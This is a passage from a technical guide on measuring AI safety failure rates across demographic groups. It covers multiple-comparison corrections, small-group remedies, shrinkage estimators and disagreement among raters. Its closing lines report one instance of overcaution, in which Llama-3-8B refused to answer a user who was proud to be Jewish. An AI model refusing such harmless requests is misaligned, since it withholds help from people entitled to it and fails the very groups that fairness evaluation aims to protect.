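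Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of conversations each group needs. If the evaluator with 6,000 conversations compares every group with one reference group and uses Bonferroni's correction, those conversations are enough for eight groups instead of 13. Comparing every pair would require even more conversations per group, since 13 groups make 78 pairs. Sutariya and Petersen reduce the number of tests by comparing each group with people who differ on all its traits. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This leaves out young men and older women, so it can't show whether sex, age or the combination explains a gap.

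Developers can also misuse either correction. Adding dozens of irrelevant groups makes a family-wise correction stricter and can hide a real failure. Adding groups that obviously do badly makes a false-discovery correction less strict for the others. Evaluators should therefore fix the list of groups before seeing the results. They should also correct for every comparison they make, not only those they publish, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does.

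### What to do with groups that are too small

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes. Suppose a system fails 30% of the time overall, and a group has two cases. If the group's true failure rate were also 30%, both cases would still fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The table compares four common ways of handling small groups.

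| Remedy | Advantage | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | More precise results for each group | The overall failure rate among actual users |
| Merging categories | More cases per category | Differences between the merged groups |
| Minimum size | Fewer wild estimates, more privacy | Failures in groups below the minimum |
| Dropping groups | A shorter report | That anyone considered the group |

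Oversampling means collecting more cases from a small group than its share of users would produce. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random sample of 6,000 conversations includes about 120 from that group. The evaluator can collect 430 instead. Sutariya and Petersen built a chest X-ray test set this way, aiming for 35 examples of each of 11 labels from each of five racial groups, though some combinations of label and group didn't have that many.

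An oversampled test set gives the wrong overall failure rate unless the evaluator weights the groups by their real shares of users. Suppose a system fails 20% of the time for a group that makes up 2% of users and 5% of the time for everyone else. Its overall failure rate is 5.3%, but a test set where the small group supplies half the cases would give an unweighted rate of 12.5%. Weighting is easy, so oversampling is the best remedy when more cases are available, as they nearly always are for chatbot tests with invented prompts.

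Groups can be merged without new data. In New York's first example, combining Native American women with Native American men gives 18 selected out of 41 and an impact ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. The women's low ratio no longer appears, and the merged category is still small enough for the auditor to exclude under the city's 2% rule. Because the women's ratio was so uncertain, the merged figure isn't necessarily more misleading, but it measures the result for Native American men and women together, not for the women alone.

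The least informative merged category is "Other", whose members may have little in common. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI workers, merged small groups into "Other" and also divided respondents into majority and minority groups. An evaluator should merge groups only if the system is likely to fail on them for the same reason, as with speakers of closely related dialects, and should decide this before seeing the results. The next section covers shrinkage, which uses data from other groups to improve estimates for small groups without merging them.

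An evaluator can also merge data over time. When numbers are too small to be reliable, the Code of Federal Regulations allows evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. This makes sense for a hiring test that stays the same for years, but it is riskier for a chatbot because last year's conversations may have been with a different model.

A minimum group size can protect anonymity or make failure rates precise, and evaluators often confuse these purposes. Abdulsalam and colleagues protected respondents' anonymity by reporting only groups of at least 30 people across employers, or 10 within one employer. Thirty cases are far too few for a precise failure rate. If three of them fail, the interval runs from 3% to 26%. A minimum chosen for precision should come from the planning formula, but it can be hard to enforce. The clinical audit would have had no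 groups to report if it had required 8,000 patients in each.

Dropping small groups without saying so is the worst option. Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalise people who are already marginalised, and it also makes a system look fairer than the evidence supports. To protect privacy, an evaluator can withhold a group's failure rate but still list the group and explain the omission. When the prompts are invented, privacy is not a reason to withhold the rate.

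*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends publishing each group's size, raw gap and confidence interval, along with the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. In its simulations, the method confirmed a real 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper therefore treats a group without a confirmed gap as unresolved rather than fairly served. If there is reason to suspect harm to a group too small to test, it suggests examining how the system makes its decisions, including which features it uses and how they relate to group membership.

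## Estimating small groups with help from larger ones

Forty test cases are too few to give a useful failure rate on their own. But an evaluator who has also tested other groups knows roughly how much failure rates vary, and can judge how far to trust an extreme result. If most groups have failure rates between 5% and 11%, a rate of 20% on 40 cases is probably partly due to chance. Shrinkage, also called smoothing, pulls such a result towards a value predicted from all the groups together.

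### How much a group's own result counts

The standard method is the Fay–Herriot model, named after two statisticians who used it in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places. It takes a weighted average for each group:

smoothed estimate = *w* × (group's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (predicted rate)

*w* = between-group variance ÷ (between-group variance + sampling variance)

The between-group variance measures how much the true failure rates differ. The sampling variance is the square of the group's standard error. In the simplest version, the predicted rate is the overall rate.

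Suppose the overall failure rate is 8% and the groups' true rates typically differ from it by 3 percentage points, so the between-group variance is 3² = 9. The table shows what happens to two groups that both have a measured rate of 20%.

| Cases | Sampling variance | Weight on own result | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 9 ÷ 49 = 0.18 | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 9 ÷ 10.6 = 0.85 | 18.2% |

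The weighted average is usually more accurate than either the group's own rate or the overall rate. For a typical group with 40 cases, the group's own rate is off by about 4.3 points, the overall rate by about 3, and the weighted average by about 2.5.

The evaluator has to estimate both variances. The between-group variance is the observed spread minus the part due to chance, as in Lum and colleagues' correction. If nothing remains, *w* is zero and every group gets the predicted rate. The report would then show no differences, possibly only because the samples were too small to reveal any.

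When a group has no failures, its sampling variance is calculated as zero, so *w* is 1 and the estimate stays at 0%, however few cases the group has. A pooled variance, which combines data from all the groups, avoids this. In the example, it is about 18 for a group with 40 cases, so *w* is 0.33. The estimate for a group with no failures is then 5.4%, and the estimate for the group with a 20% observed failure rate is 12% instead of 10%.

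*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of weighted average on language-model benchmarks, mostly divided by topic or task. On multiple-choice questions, its squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the groups' own results and 20% lower than that of the predictions. With 10 questions per group, the predictions alone were slightly more accurate than the groups' own results, but with 50 they had about 50% more squared error. The weighted average was more accurate than the groups' own results at both sizes.

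### Predicting a group's rate from its traits

The overall failure rate is a crude prediction for a group defined by several traits. Suppose a chatbot fails older people and dialect writers unusually often, and these separate effects together predict a 15% failure rate for older dialect writers. If their measured rate is 20% on 40 cases, giving that rate the same weight of 0.18 produces an estimate of about 16%, compared with 10% when the overall rate is used as the prediction.

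Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, make such predictions in four steps:

1. Calculate each group's own rate and its pooled sampling variance.
2. Describe each group by its separate traits, its exact combination of traits and, if useful, background facts such as its members' average number of hospital stays.
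3. Fit a regression that minimises the sum of (estimate − own rate)² ÷ sampling variance, plus a penalty λ multiplied by the total size of the coefficients.
4. Choose λ by repeatedly fitting the regression on nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the other tenth.

The regression returns each group's own rate when λ is zero and the same average for all groups when λ is very large. At values in between, it gives a small group its own effect only if the evidence for that effect outweighs the penalty.

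Herlihy and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population and drew samples of 5,000, which they divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Almost half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients were Hispanic women aged 80 or over. Structured regression was much more accurate than estimates from each group's data alone, especially for small groups, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower without missing the true value more often. But two simpler shrinkage methods were about as accurate, so most of the improvement probably came from shrinkage itself.

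Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build a group's rate from separate effects:

group's rate = shared level + effect of sex + effect of age + effect of this combination

SureMap assumes that each type of effect follows a bell curve centred on zero. A wide curve for age allows the failure rate to vary a lot between ages, while a narrow one makes the method shrink those differences. The method needs one width for each type of effect, which comes to four for two traits and eight for three.

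SureMap chooses the widths that minimise Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the squared error of the smoothed results without setting any cases aside. The formula adds how far smoothing moves the groups' results to how strongly each estimate still depends on its own group's data. Too much smoothing raises the first part, and too little raises the second. SureMap then uses the chosen widths to calculate each group's most probable rate.

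On diabetes records and on Llama 3 70B's predictions of people's incomes, SureMap was more accurate than structured regression and the other methods tested. On speech recognition, it did about as well as an older shrinkage method. The gains were largest for small groups.

Organisations that use the same AI model can also help each other by sharing group averages and counts, without individual records. Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian data and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories. When they used a tenth of the data, combining information across these places halved the typical error compared with using each place's own result, and improved the estimates in all but two. A school with few pupils who write in a dialect could similarly use results from other schools with the same chatbot.

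### Adding automatic grades

Human graders are expensive, but a language model can grade every case cheaply. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, combine automatic grades for all cases with human grades for a random sample. They begin by correcting each group's human-graded result:

corrected rate = human rate in sample + λ × (automatic rate in all cases − automatic rate in sample)

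Here λ measures how well automatic grades predict human ones, and is estimated by a regression across all the groups. Suppose people judge 20% of a group's 40 sampled conversations unsafe. The automatic grader also flags 20% of the sample, but only 12% of all the group's conversations, so the sample probably has a higher share of unsafe conversations than the whole group. If λ is 0.5, the corrected rate is 20% + 0.5 × (12% − 20%) = 16%.

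The corrected rates then go into a Fay–Herriot model, which uses each group's average automatic grade to predict its rate. An extended version also draws more information from closely related groups, such as different types of maths question.

Kawano and colleagues tested the method by estimating the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task, with about 27 questions sampled from each. They used earlier models' results on the same questions instead of automatic grades. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

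| Method | Weak predictor (one earlier model's answers) | Strong predictor (share of earlier models that were right) |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own result | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Smoothing towards the overall average | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Correction without smoothing | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Correction and smoothing | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Correction and smoothing with related groups | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Smoothing towards the overall average barely helped, probably because phi-4's accuracy varied so much between tasks that the average was a poor predictor of accuracy on any one task. Most of the improvement came from good predictors. Setting λ to fit the data also mattered, since applying the full correction (λ = 1) with the weak predictor raised the error to 10.6 points.

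A second test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 chatbot responses for satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues divided the responses into 63 groups by model and type of conversation, and sampled a tenth of the ratings. Automatic grades for every response cost about six dollars. Prediction-powered smoothing reduced the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.5, but it also used information that strongly predicts satisfaction, such as whether the user had preferred a response to the alternatives. With automatic grades alone, the error fell to 2.3 points, or to 1.9 when the estimates also drew on related groups.

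Both tests measured averages that are easier to estimate than the rate of a rare safety failure, and neither divided people by demographic traits. An automatic grader may also work worse for some groups. If it misses insults written in a dialect, the predicted failure rate for people who write in that dialect will be too low. Human grades can correct this if there are enough of them, but the estimate for a small group relies mostly on the prediction. The method also treats human grades as correct, although raters may disagree.

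### Why the sample must be random

Kawano and colleagues also used PRISM to show what happens when the human-graded cases are not a random sample. At each turn, users had chosen one response over the others, rating the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rest 54.1. The researchers drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to be included as a rejected one, then analysed the samples as if they were random.

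If users had chosen half of all responses, the true average rating would be 67.9, but such a sample would average about 63.8. Ten times as many ratings collected in the same way would still average about 63.8, with a much narrower confidence interval around that wrong number. In the PRISM test, the error also persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

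Automatic grades would not have corrected for the sample having too many rejected responses, because the automatic grader scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while users rated them about 28 points higher.

Safety teams can easily end up with this kind of sample, because conversations often reach human reviewers after a complaint or an automatic flag. They can still review flagged conversations more often if they know every conversation's chance of selection and weight it by the inverse of that chance. A flagged conversation with a 50% chance counts as two, and an unflagged one with a 1% chance counts as 100. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends directing more of an audit towards small populations and rare situations, because random testing rarely detects harm there. Weighting keeps this extra testing from biasing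 the results.

### When a small group really is worse

Shrinkage improves accuracy on average by assuming that extreme results are partly due to chance. When the system really does fail unusually often for a small group, this assumption hides the problem. Suppose a group has 40 cases and a true failure rate of 20%, and the developer investigates any group with an estimate above 15%. The group's observed failure rate would exceed 15% in about 71% of tests. With the pooled variance from the earlier example, the smoothed estimate would exceed 15% in only 9% of tests, because the group would need at least 12 failures instead of seven.

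Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap's estimates are biased towards smaller differences between groups and could make a system look fairer than it is. Herlihy and colleagues saw the estimated differences shrink when they applied structured regression to five commercial speech-recognition systems. The method lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, who had the highest, and raised it for white women, who had the lowest. The differences shrank more when they counted the 105 speakers, instead of the 4,282 recordings, as independent cases.

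Confidence intervals may not reveal the problem. Fogliato and colleagues' 95% intervals are meant to cover the true values of 95% of groups on average, not to cover each group's true value 95% of the time. With 20 groups, the intervals could meet that target while always missing the outlier's true value, as long as they always covered the other 19.

A measure that focuses on the worst-served groups can still miss a small one if it smooths the results first. *MESD* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) compares how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are for different groups. Its measure gives the most weight to comparisons involving the worst-served groups, but it first shrinks small groups' results towards the average, so a small group with very poor results may no longer be among the worst.

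The simplest safeguard is to publish the raw counts beside the smoothed estimate. A report could state that the system failed in eight of 40 cases (20%, with an interval from 10% to 35%) and that the smoothed estimate is 10%. Readers could then see that the smoothed estimate is at the bottom of the range supported by the group's own data. A model can also use data from other groups to produce an estimate for a group with no graded cases, and the raw counts would show when this has happened.

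Interaction terms give partial protection against missing a problem specific to one combination of traits. Without them, a model pulls that group's estimate towards an additive prediction that leaves the problem out. Structured regression and SureMap both include a term for each exact combination, but they also shrink that term. SureMap uses one width for all of these terms, so a single outlier among many ordinary groups may not widen it much. Adding terms for pairs of traits to a three-trait model also made SureMap slightly less accurate in one test on a single organisation's data.

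### Checking a smoothed estimate

An evaluator can't choose between smoothing methods by comparing their estimates with the data used to produce them, because this favours methods that copy the noise. Checking only the overall average isn't enough either, since a method that smooths too much can get the average right and the individual groups wrong. Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, developed a better check for household surveys:

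1. Divide the sample at random into several parts, in a way that preserves its original design.
2. Calculate the smoothed estimates without one of the parts.
3. Compare each group's smoothed estimate with its own result in the part left out.
4. Repeat for every part, average the squared differences and correct for the noise that the split creates.

Leaving out a whole group at a time is a poor substitute. It tests how well a method predicts groups with no data, and Dong and Li show that it can rank the methods in the wrong order.

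Their check can still favor a method that reproduces the sample's own error. If the whole sample happens to contain too many failures, its parts will too on average, so such a method will score well. Dong and Li calculate a limit on this bias, but on PRISM the limit was so conservative that it couldn't be used to choose between any two methods. Kawano and colleagues estimate the bias and subtract it. With their correction, the reported error of the chosen method was 1.07 times its true error, compared with 4 times for an uncorrected check.

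Even the corrected score is an average across groups, so a method can get the best score while being badly wrong about one group. Kawano and colleagues weighted the PRISM groups by their share of responses, which makes small groups count for less. For a safety evaluation, it is better to weight groups equally and to score the smallest ones separately.

### When to smooth and when to collect more cases

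Smoothing helps evaluators decide which groups to investigate first. In the earlier example, ranking by raw failure rate would put a group that failed 20% of 40 cases above one that failed 15% of 1,000. After smoothing, the estimates are about 10% and 14%, so the larger group, which has stronger evidence of a problem, comes first. The smaller group should still get additional test cases if the possible harm is severe.

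Smoothing also suits routine monitoring of many groups, where human grades are scarce and raw rates would cause frequent false alarms. But it may delay the detection of a new problem in a small group, so plotting the raw rate as well would help.

A group needs its own sample when someone will rely on that group's result, such as a school deciding whether a chatbot is safe for pupils who write in a dialect. Fogliato and colleagues caution that methods designed to minimise the average error across all groups are the wrong choice when only some groups matter. With an overall rate of 8% and true differences between groups of about 3 points, a group's own result gets half the weight in the combined estimate at about 80 cases and nine-tenths at about 740. If the evaluator can write new prompts for the group, collecting those cases is safer than borrowing data from groups the system may treat differently.

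## When raters from different groups disagree about what is unsafe

To calculate a failure rate, an evaluator must first decide which outputs are failures. When raters disagree, the evaluator has to combine their judgements into one label for each output, usually by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that 48 datasets used a simple majority, 27 used extra raters and eight used meetings to settle disagreements.

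Suppose 20% of an evaluator's raters belong to a group in which 80% call a chatbot's response unsafe. Of the other raters, 30% call it unsafe. The overall share is:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

A majority vote records the response as safe, although four in five members of the group rated it unsafe. The group would have to make up more than 40% of the raters to change the verdict. If 10 of 100 responses are like this one and everyone agrees that the rest are safe, the system's failure rate is 0% by a majority vote of all raters and 10% by a majority vote of the group.

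With a small panel, the label also depends on who happens to be chosen. A random panel of five has a 33% chance of including nobody from the group. It would vote "unsafe" about 32% of the time, compared with 94% for a panel of five group members. Readers often can't tell which kind of panel produced a label, because more than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* don't report their raters' demographics.

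### Chatbot conversations rated in 2023

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues believed their 2023 paper, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, was the first to study how raters' demographics affect safety ratings of chatbot conversations. In the study, 252 people in the United States and India rated 1,340 conversations in which users tried to provoke a chatbot, with 60 to 104 people rating each conversation.

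In one conversation, the user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of 104 American raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters, so a majority vote among the White raters would not have labeled it unsafe.

One conversation proves little, and some people are strict raters whatever group they belong to. Homan and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, which estimates each rater's general strictness and each conversation's general riskiness along with the effects of demographic traits:

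tendency to say "unsafe" = baseline + rater's strictness + conversation's riskiness + effects of traits

Ethnicity made little clear difference by itself, but it interacted with raters' gender and education and with the severity of the conversation. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, a rise of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 for White raters.

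Some of these estimates are uncertain. The study had only ten Indigenous raters, and it estimated that those without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.71. Adding interactions also barely improved the model's overall predictions. Age had a strong effect on its own, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The results section describes older raters as giving fewer "safe" ratings, while the discussion describes younger raters as more likely to say "unsafe". The study supports examining combinations of traits, but it doesn't reliably show which combinations matter.

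### Thirty groups rating the same images

Comparing combinations of demographic traits properly takes enough raters in each combination. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset called DIVE, built with 637 raters in 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt, scoring on a five-point scale how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Each image received about 32 ratings.

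The reliability of the ratings was 0.24, on a measure that compares the raters' disagreement with what chance would produce:

reliability = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The raters therefore disagreed 76% as much as they would have if they had assigned the same scores at random. Disagreement was high partly because the researchers favoured images that had already divided raters trained in a safety policy. A typical test set would probably produce more agreement.

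Differences between broad groups were small. If a woman and a man rate the same image, the woman has a 55% chance of giving the higher score for harm to herself, where 50% would mean no difference. If a Black rater and a White rater do the same, the Black rater has a 57% chance of giving the higher score. These figures fell to 52% and 53% when raters judged harm to others. The image raters in *Just a strange pic* (2025) also agreed more about harm to others than about harm to themselves, so the wording of the question affects how much disagreement an evaluator finds.

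Rastogi and colleagues measured each group's cohesion with the group association index:

group association index = agreement within the group ÷ agreement between the group and everyone else

A value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. The index was 1.12 for all Black raters, 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. Only these three values remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. South Asian women (1.15) and several other combined groups were also above 1, but East Asian and Latinx members of Generation X were at 0.83. The researchers conclude that combined groups are more cohesive than broad ones. Their figures support this much better for younger Black raters than for combined groups in general.

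A group whose members agree with each other more than with outsiders may still not have a shared view. If agreement is 0.28 within the group and 0.20 with outsiders, the index, which is the ratio of the two, is 1.4, but agreement of 0.28 is still low.

The researchers simulated panels of five raters to see whether these differences would change verdicts. They repeatedly compared the average score of a panel from one group with that of a panel drawn from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 5% to 6%) that other raters would probably have passed.

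### Differences between cultures

DIVE's raters all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that recorded both their raters' demographics and their countries, and found eight among 1,062 candidates.

They sorted the raters' countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, which places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The zones don't strictly follow geography, so Guatemala and the Philippines are both in the "Latin America" zone.

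Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to a multilevel model reduced the unexplained variance between raters by an average of 5.25%. Adding cultural zone instead reduced it by an average of 5.08%, ranging from 0.4% to 18.4% across the eight datasets. In six of the datasets, cultural zone improved the predictions even when the model already included demographics. The exceptions were DIVE and a dataset with 97% of its raters in one zone. An evaluator who balances a pool by age, gender and ethnicity but recruits in one country can therefore miss cultural differences that affect the labels.

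Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a pool without cultural diversity would wrongly pass as safe. They divided the two scales into four quadrants and looked for items that most people in exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. For one item, a post criticising the Roman Catholic Church, all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries objected, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The method initially treats every possible share of objectors as equally likely. Given these ratings, the probability that most people would object is 98.4% in the first quadrant and 0.2% in the second. The probability that most people would object in the first but not the second is therefore 0.984 × 0.998, or about 98%.

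The researchers counted an item as culturally sensitive if this probability was above 50%. Of all items, safe and unsafe, about 10% qualified in most of the datasets, and 3% did in a dataset about the severity of harmful topics. Even with raters from the missing quadrant, an evaluator would not catch these items by taking a majority vote of the whole pool.

The 10% figure also depends on lenient criteria. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, it falls to about 3%. On most of the rating scales, any score above "completely safe" counted as unsafe, and a quadrant needed only three ratings. If every rater had the same one-in-three chance of objecting to an item, and two quadrants each supplied three raters, the item would still qualify as culturally sensitive about 19% of the time. Most of the datasets averaged 26 or more ratings per item, so chance probably had a smaller effect than that,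 but Saakyan and colleagues call the result a rough estimate.

### Group averages and individual raters

If demographics account for about 5% of the variance between raters, most of the differences must be between individuals in the same group. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 100 American raters scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The figures for traits are low partly because a rater's traits can't explain why one prompt is more harmful than another.

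Individual raters can differ greatly in how often they flag content. In the data used for *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026), 348 people labelled English tweets, and the share each person called sexist ranged from 10.5% to 93%. Some of that range is because different panels saw different tweets.

Two groups can differ reliably even when raters within each group vary widely. Suppose the share of outputs that a rater calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across all raters, a variance of 400. If membership in one of two equal-sized groups explains 5% of that variance, or 20, each group's average is √20 ≈ 4.5 points from the overall average, and the groups differ by about 9 points. The standard deviation within each group is still about 19.5 points. With 100 raters per group, the standard error of the gap is about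 2.8 points.

A rater's group is a weak predictor of that person's judgements, but changing the mix of groups can still move a borderline output from "safe" to "unsafe". Because members of a group disagree with each other, one or two people can't represent it. If 80% of a group would call an output unsafe, a sample of 20 members estimates that share with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. When money is short, Homan and colleagues suggest giving each rater fewer items so that more people can rate each one.

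### Grouping raters by values or behaviour

Since demographics predict little about individuals, some researchers group raters by their values or past ratings instead. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model briefly describe each rater's apparent values, based on some of that rater's judgements. A second model used the description to predict the rater's other judgements. The researchers then sorted the raters into clusters, each with one shared description.

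On a set of chatbot safety ratings, sorting raters into two clusters kept 60% of the useful information in their past judgements. Raters in one cluster tolerated offensive language, and those in the other were sensitive to potential harm. The two clusters predicted ratings better than any demographic grouping, the best of which was country. When the researchers used four clusters, each had a similar mix of demographic groups.

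Other papers group raters directly by their answers. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found that moral views varied widely within demographic groups, and sorted 57 raters into two clusters by their answers to a moral questionnaire. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clustered raters by how often they gave the same label to the same item.

These methods predict individual ratings better and don't assume that people of the same ethnicity think alike. Sorensen and colleagues add that people can choose their values but not their birthplace, so it may be fairer to represent them by their values. But a value profile is still a guess about someone's private beliefs, and that person may not want anyone to make it.

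Evaluators also have good reasons to keep reporting results by demographic group. A cluster built from strict ratings will report more failures by construction. The cluster also doesn't show whether the people objecting are the ones the output could hurt. Black raters were much more likely to object to the conversation about a lynching tree, and that matters even if a cluster of strict raters would have predicted the labels better. Evaluators can also recruit people by age or country before a study starts, but they usually learn how those people rate only afterwards.

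How well demographics predict people's answers also varies by task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found a weak demographic signal in chatbot safety ratings but a strong one in ratings of toxic comments, especially for age. Sorensen and colleagues found that demographics predicted answers to a political opinion survey better than value profiles did. They accept that evaluators still need demographic data to check for disparities and ensure representation.

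It makes sense to recruit raters by demographics and country, then also analyse the ratings by rater behaviour. This can show whether a gap between two groups is widespread or comes from a few unusually strict raters.

### Misread instructions, unclear rules and different values

People use rating scales differently, so two groups can give different scores without disagreeing about safety. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) calculated what share of the items given each score, from 0 to 4, were unsafe according to a reference standard. The table shows two invented groups.

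| Score given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: share unsafe | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Group B: share unsafe | 5% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 95% |

Each step up in group A's scores indicates more danger. Group B separates the clearest cases as well as group A does, but its scores of 1, 2 and 3 all indicate the same level of danger. An evaluator who counts every score of 3 or more as unsafe would therefore misread many of group B's ratings.

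When Mishra and colleagues applied this method to the DIVE ratings, the result depended on whose ratings they used as the reference. Higher scores from East Asian and Latinx groups were the least reliable sign of greater severity as labelled by trained policy raters, but Black groups' scores were the least consistent with those of the other crowd raters. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the written policy may cover harms to historically marginalised people that the crowd overlooks.

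They warn against using their measures to exclude groups. An evaluator who dropped raters for disagreeing with the crowd would have been most likely to drop Black raters. Ordinary quality checks carry some of the same risk. Homan and colleagues removed 31 raters for signs of carelessness. One of those signs was disagreeing unusually often with the other raters, although they also inspected the response patterns by hand.

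Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find out what raters were objecting to. They used 350 chatbot conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. A language model listed what each conversation contained, such as a false claim by the user or a follow-up question from the chatbot. A program then learned simple rules of the form "unsafe if the user does this and the chatbot does that" to approximate each rater's labels. The researchers compared these rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels.

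Some differences arose because raters misread the instructions. They marked conversations unsafe because the user was abusive, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Other differences arose in cases the policy didn't clearly cover. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute a third set of differences to values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and then changed the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

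The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. Raters who misread the instructions need better training, unclear rules need rewriting, and a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count. But these causes are hard to tell apart because, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, the learned rules describe what raters object to but not why. The flat-Earth case could easily be another gap in the policy, since it also depends on whether changing the subject is good enough.

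An evaluator can separate the causes more directly by including a few conversations in which the user is abusive and the chatbot plainly refuses. Anyone who marks those unsafe has probably misread the task. The evaluator can then clarify the disputed rules and ask the same people to rate the items again. If the gap between groups closes, the rules were unclear. If it remains among people who can explain the rules correctly, the most likely cause is a difference in values. Repeating some items unchanged shows how often raters give the same item a different rating the second time.

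### Choosing whose label counts

Once any misunderstandings are resolved, the evaluator has to decide which responses to label unsafe. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 responses, and nearly everyone calls five of them unsafe. Another ten seem unsafe only to most members of the group those responses describe, and three more seem unsafe only to most members of a second group. The developer's written policy forbids the first five and four of the ten. The failure rate therefore depends on whose judgement the evaluator uses.

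| Who decides | Failure rate | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 5% | Harms that affect everyone alike | Depends on who is in the pool |
| Experts applying a written policy | 9% | Harms that rules can define precisely | Misses whatever the policy misses |
| Majority of the group described | 15% | Hateful text and stereotypes | Ignores harm to anyone else |
| Majority of any one group | 18% | Finding cases to review | Rises with the number of groups |

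Expert labels are the most consistent, and they suit harms such as instructions for making a weapon, where an untrained rater may not recognise the danger. They work less well for bias. In DIVE, the trained policy raters and two automatic safety classifiers missed many of the bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the researchers favoured images on which the policy raters disagreed and used the higher of each diverse rater's two harm scores.

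Some experts can come from outside the developer's own country. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several Asian countries, has raters apply a written standard within each country's legal and social context. They judge cultural appropriateness separately, so a rude answer doesn't have to count as dangerous. India had only 12 raters, four for each of three languages, which is too few to distinguish a group's view from those of a few individuals.

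The affected group's label is the strongest choice for hateful text, because its members are the people the text could hurt. They may still disagree among themselves, as in the opening example, where a fifth of the group thought the response was safe, so the evaluator should publish the split as well as the verdict. Rating can also be distressing, so Rastogi and colleagues hid each image until the rater chose to see it, and let raters skip it. For self-harm advice, clinicians' judgements are needed too, because being affected doesn't make someone an expert on which advice is dangerous.

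Counting a response as unsafe whenever most raters in any one group object protects small groups from being outvoted, but it easily produces false alarms. Suppose 10% of people in every group would call a response unsafe, and the evaluator has three raters from each of 30 groups. There is a 57% chance that at least two raters from the same group will object, so that the response is counted as unsafe.

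Oesterling and colleagues propose a related approach that adds the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules. The added rules can only increase the number of responses labeled unsafe, so the approach would count all of a group's objections but not its view that a response is harmless. This matters because a chatbot can also fail people by being too cautious, as when Llama-3-8B refused to answer a user who was proud to be Jewish.

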